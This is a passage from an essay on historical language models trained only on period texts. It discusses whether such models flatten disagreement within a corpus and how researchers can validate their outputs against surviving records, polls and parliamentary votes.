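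One response is to use narrower corpora, as Fittschen and colleagues did when they trained a separate model for each of five periods. Breen's post on Res Obscura proposes the cheaper method of giving copies of a single period-only model different conversational training. One copy could learn from Old Bailey trials, another from herbals, and a third from incident reports by railway conductors in colonial India. Nobody has shown that this produces distinct perspectives rather than just distinct ways of speaking. The country models trained on PLURAL give some reason for doubt, since models that started from the same base kept only about 18% of the differences between countries.

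A corpus can always be narrowed further, because any two people can disagree, but each division leaves less text to learn from. Corpora don't have to be unanimous to be compared, though. Suppose that 70% of the articles in one newspaper present justice as a matter of equality, and 40% do in another. Both newspapers are divided, but they still differ by 30 percentage points. To check whether this gap is meaningful, a researcher can split each newspaper's articles at random, train a model on each half, and measure how much the halves differ. A gap of 30 points is informative if the halves differ by 5, but probably not if they differ by 25.

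No period has a single outlook, so one model cannot represent a whole period, and "an LM from 1930" is a poor name for a public chatbot. This does not undermine comparisons between corpora, as long as researchers report the disagreement within each corpus as well as the difference between them.

### Do models flatten disagreement?

A corpus may contain plenty of disagreement that a model fails to reproduce. Nelson and Einhorn report that when researchers use models to simulate living populations, the answers consistently cluster within a fairly narrow range of positions, whether the models answer surveys, take part in experiments or write open-ended replies. This happens even when the prompt describes a specific group or individual. Underwood and colleagues cite Bisbee and others, who found that model-generated survey answers under-represent minority opinions in particular.

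An average can hide this problem. Suppose half of a population answers 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the other half answers 6. A model that always answers 4 matches the population's average exactly, but it represents a divided population as agreeing on a position nobody holds. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 4 for the people's answers and 0 for the model's.

Nelson and Einhorn suggest that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, may explain the clustering. According to this hypothesis, capable models trained on broad enough tasks come to represent the world in similar ways internally, even if their designs and training data differ. Its proponents give three possible reasons:

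- Every extra document, language or task rules out some of the representations that a model could use, so models with very broad training have fewer left to choose from.
- Larger models are better at finding the few representations that fit everything.
- Neural networks tend to prefer simple solutions, so among representations that fit the data equally well, different models are likely to settle on similar ones.

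If this is right, scale causes the loss of variety, and better engineering may not fix it. Nelson and Einhorn find this troubling because the most capable models would then be the least representative of any particular social position.

The hypothesis is a weaker objection to separate models than it might seem, because it concerns how models organise information. Two models could both represent strikes as closely related to wages and unions but give very different probabilities to a sentence that supports a strike. The first reason also depends on breadth. A model trained only on abolitionist newspapers faces different constraints from one trained only on plantation records, because neither has to fit the other's text. Talkie and its web-trained twin have the same design, but on *Chronologic* they differed widely in how often they gave the authentic period answer the highest probability.

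But the hypothesis suggests that a bigger period-only model could be worse for comparison. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can expand their corpus to well over a trillion tokens, and want to add more languages. This should make Talkie more capable and provide the wider range of sources its critics asked for. But if all the text goes into one model without provenance labels, the result will be closer to the mixture of perspectives that Nelson and Einhorn find in today's general models.

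Flattening can also happen after pretraining. Earlier experiments showed that preference training can exaggerate a majority view, and researchers may remove variety themselves when they choose which answers to use. Yakura and colleagues had Talkie complete each moral statement several times, discarded completions that were incoherent, circular or too long, and prioritized the position that appeared most often among the rest. Everyone who received a given question had to predict the same completion, which made the experiment fair. But if Talkie had approved of something in 60% of its completions and disapproved in the other 40%, participants would have seen only the approval.

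Flattening is most damaging when models stand in for people, since a simulated population should reproduce the spread of opinion. Comparisons suffer less if researchers pretrain the models separately and measure probabilities before any conversational training. Even then, *Chronologic* warns that compressing documents into a model may make them more alike, in which case a comparison would understate how much two groups differed.

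### Checking a model against people who have died

Researchers can compare a model's simulation of Brazilians with real Brazilians, but they can't survey people from 1850. Living experts are an imperfect substitute because, as *Chronologic* notes, people today can't reliably express themselves in the language of a past era.

Some mistakes are easy to catch, such as a building from 1928 in an account of 1914. Nelson and Einhorn are more concerned about a model that has the right facts but connects them through present-day morals or ideas of cause and effect. Tests of vocabulary and sentence structure would miss this. People at the time also disagreed, so there is no agreed answer to test against. And researchers are often most interested in thoughts that nobody recorded, which they can't check.

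In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026), Thierry Poibeau argues that these models represent the structure of surviving texts rather than simulate past minds or populations. That structure depends on who could write, which genres they used and what others preserved. *TimeCapsule* (2026), which recommends using period-only models to interpret history, accepts much the same limit. It describes such a model's parameters as a representation of nineteenth-century textual patterns and uses words like "knowledge" only as metaphors.

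Poibeau proposes a "validity ladder" with three levels of claim: textual, discursive and population-level. The invented letters about strikes can illustrate the differences:

- A textual claim might be that the printed letters in one corpus associate strikes with disorder. A researcher can check this by reading the letters.
- A discursive claim might be that newspapers of the time usually discussed strikes in this way. Checking it requires newspapers that were not in the corpus.
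- A population-level claim might be that most labourers opposed strikes. More newspapers won't settle this, because their editors may all have had the same preference. It takes a different kind of evidence, such as union membership rolls or records of who went on strike.

Comparing models trained on different corpora mostly involves the first two kinds of claim, so Poibeau's argument supports such comparisons as long as historians word their conclusions carefully. Using models as simulated participants requires the third kind of claim.

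*Chronologic* shows how researchers can check the lower levels without living witnesses. For 80 of its questions, the team found more than one authentic answer, sometimes from different members of the same group. One question is what a liberal British politician of the early 1840s might have said about the "necessaries of life". The team could hide one authentic answer and score it as if a model had written it, to learn how much real writers from the same setting differed. A model then only has to match an authentic answer about as closely as another politician would.

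A model can pass this test and still reveal nothing about anyone's private thoughts. Breen argues on Res Obscura that asking a chatbot that imitates Abraham Lincoln how he experienced depression will produce historical fiction, even if the model has learned only from texts of his time. Breen recommends asking about a writer's "mental furniture" instead. A model fine-tuned on the works of Athanasius Kircher, a seventeenth-century Jesuit scholar, could show which authorities he would probably cite on volcanoes, or which claims he might make that no modern scholar would. Historians could then check these answers against Kircher's books.

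Population-level claims are occasionally testable too. Yakura and colleagues compared Talkie with early Gallup polls, though on only eight questions, and state that talking to such a model does not establish what people of the period believed. For periods before polling, researchers could use recorded votes. Breen suggests re-running debates in Congress and Parliament with simulated members based on their speeches and letters, and researchers could check whether the simulated members divided as the real ones did. But politicians left an unusually full record, so success with them would be little evidence that the same model could simulate people who left few records, such as their servants.
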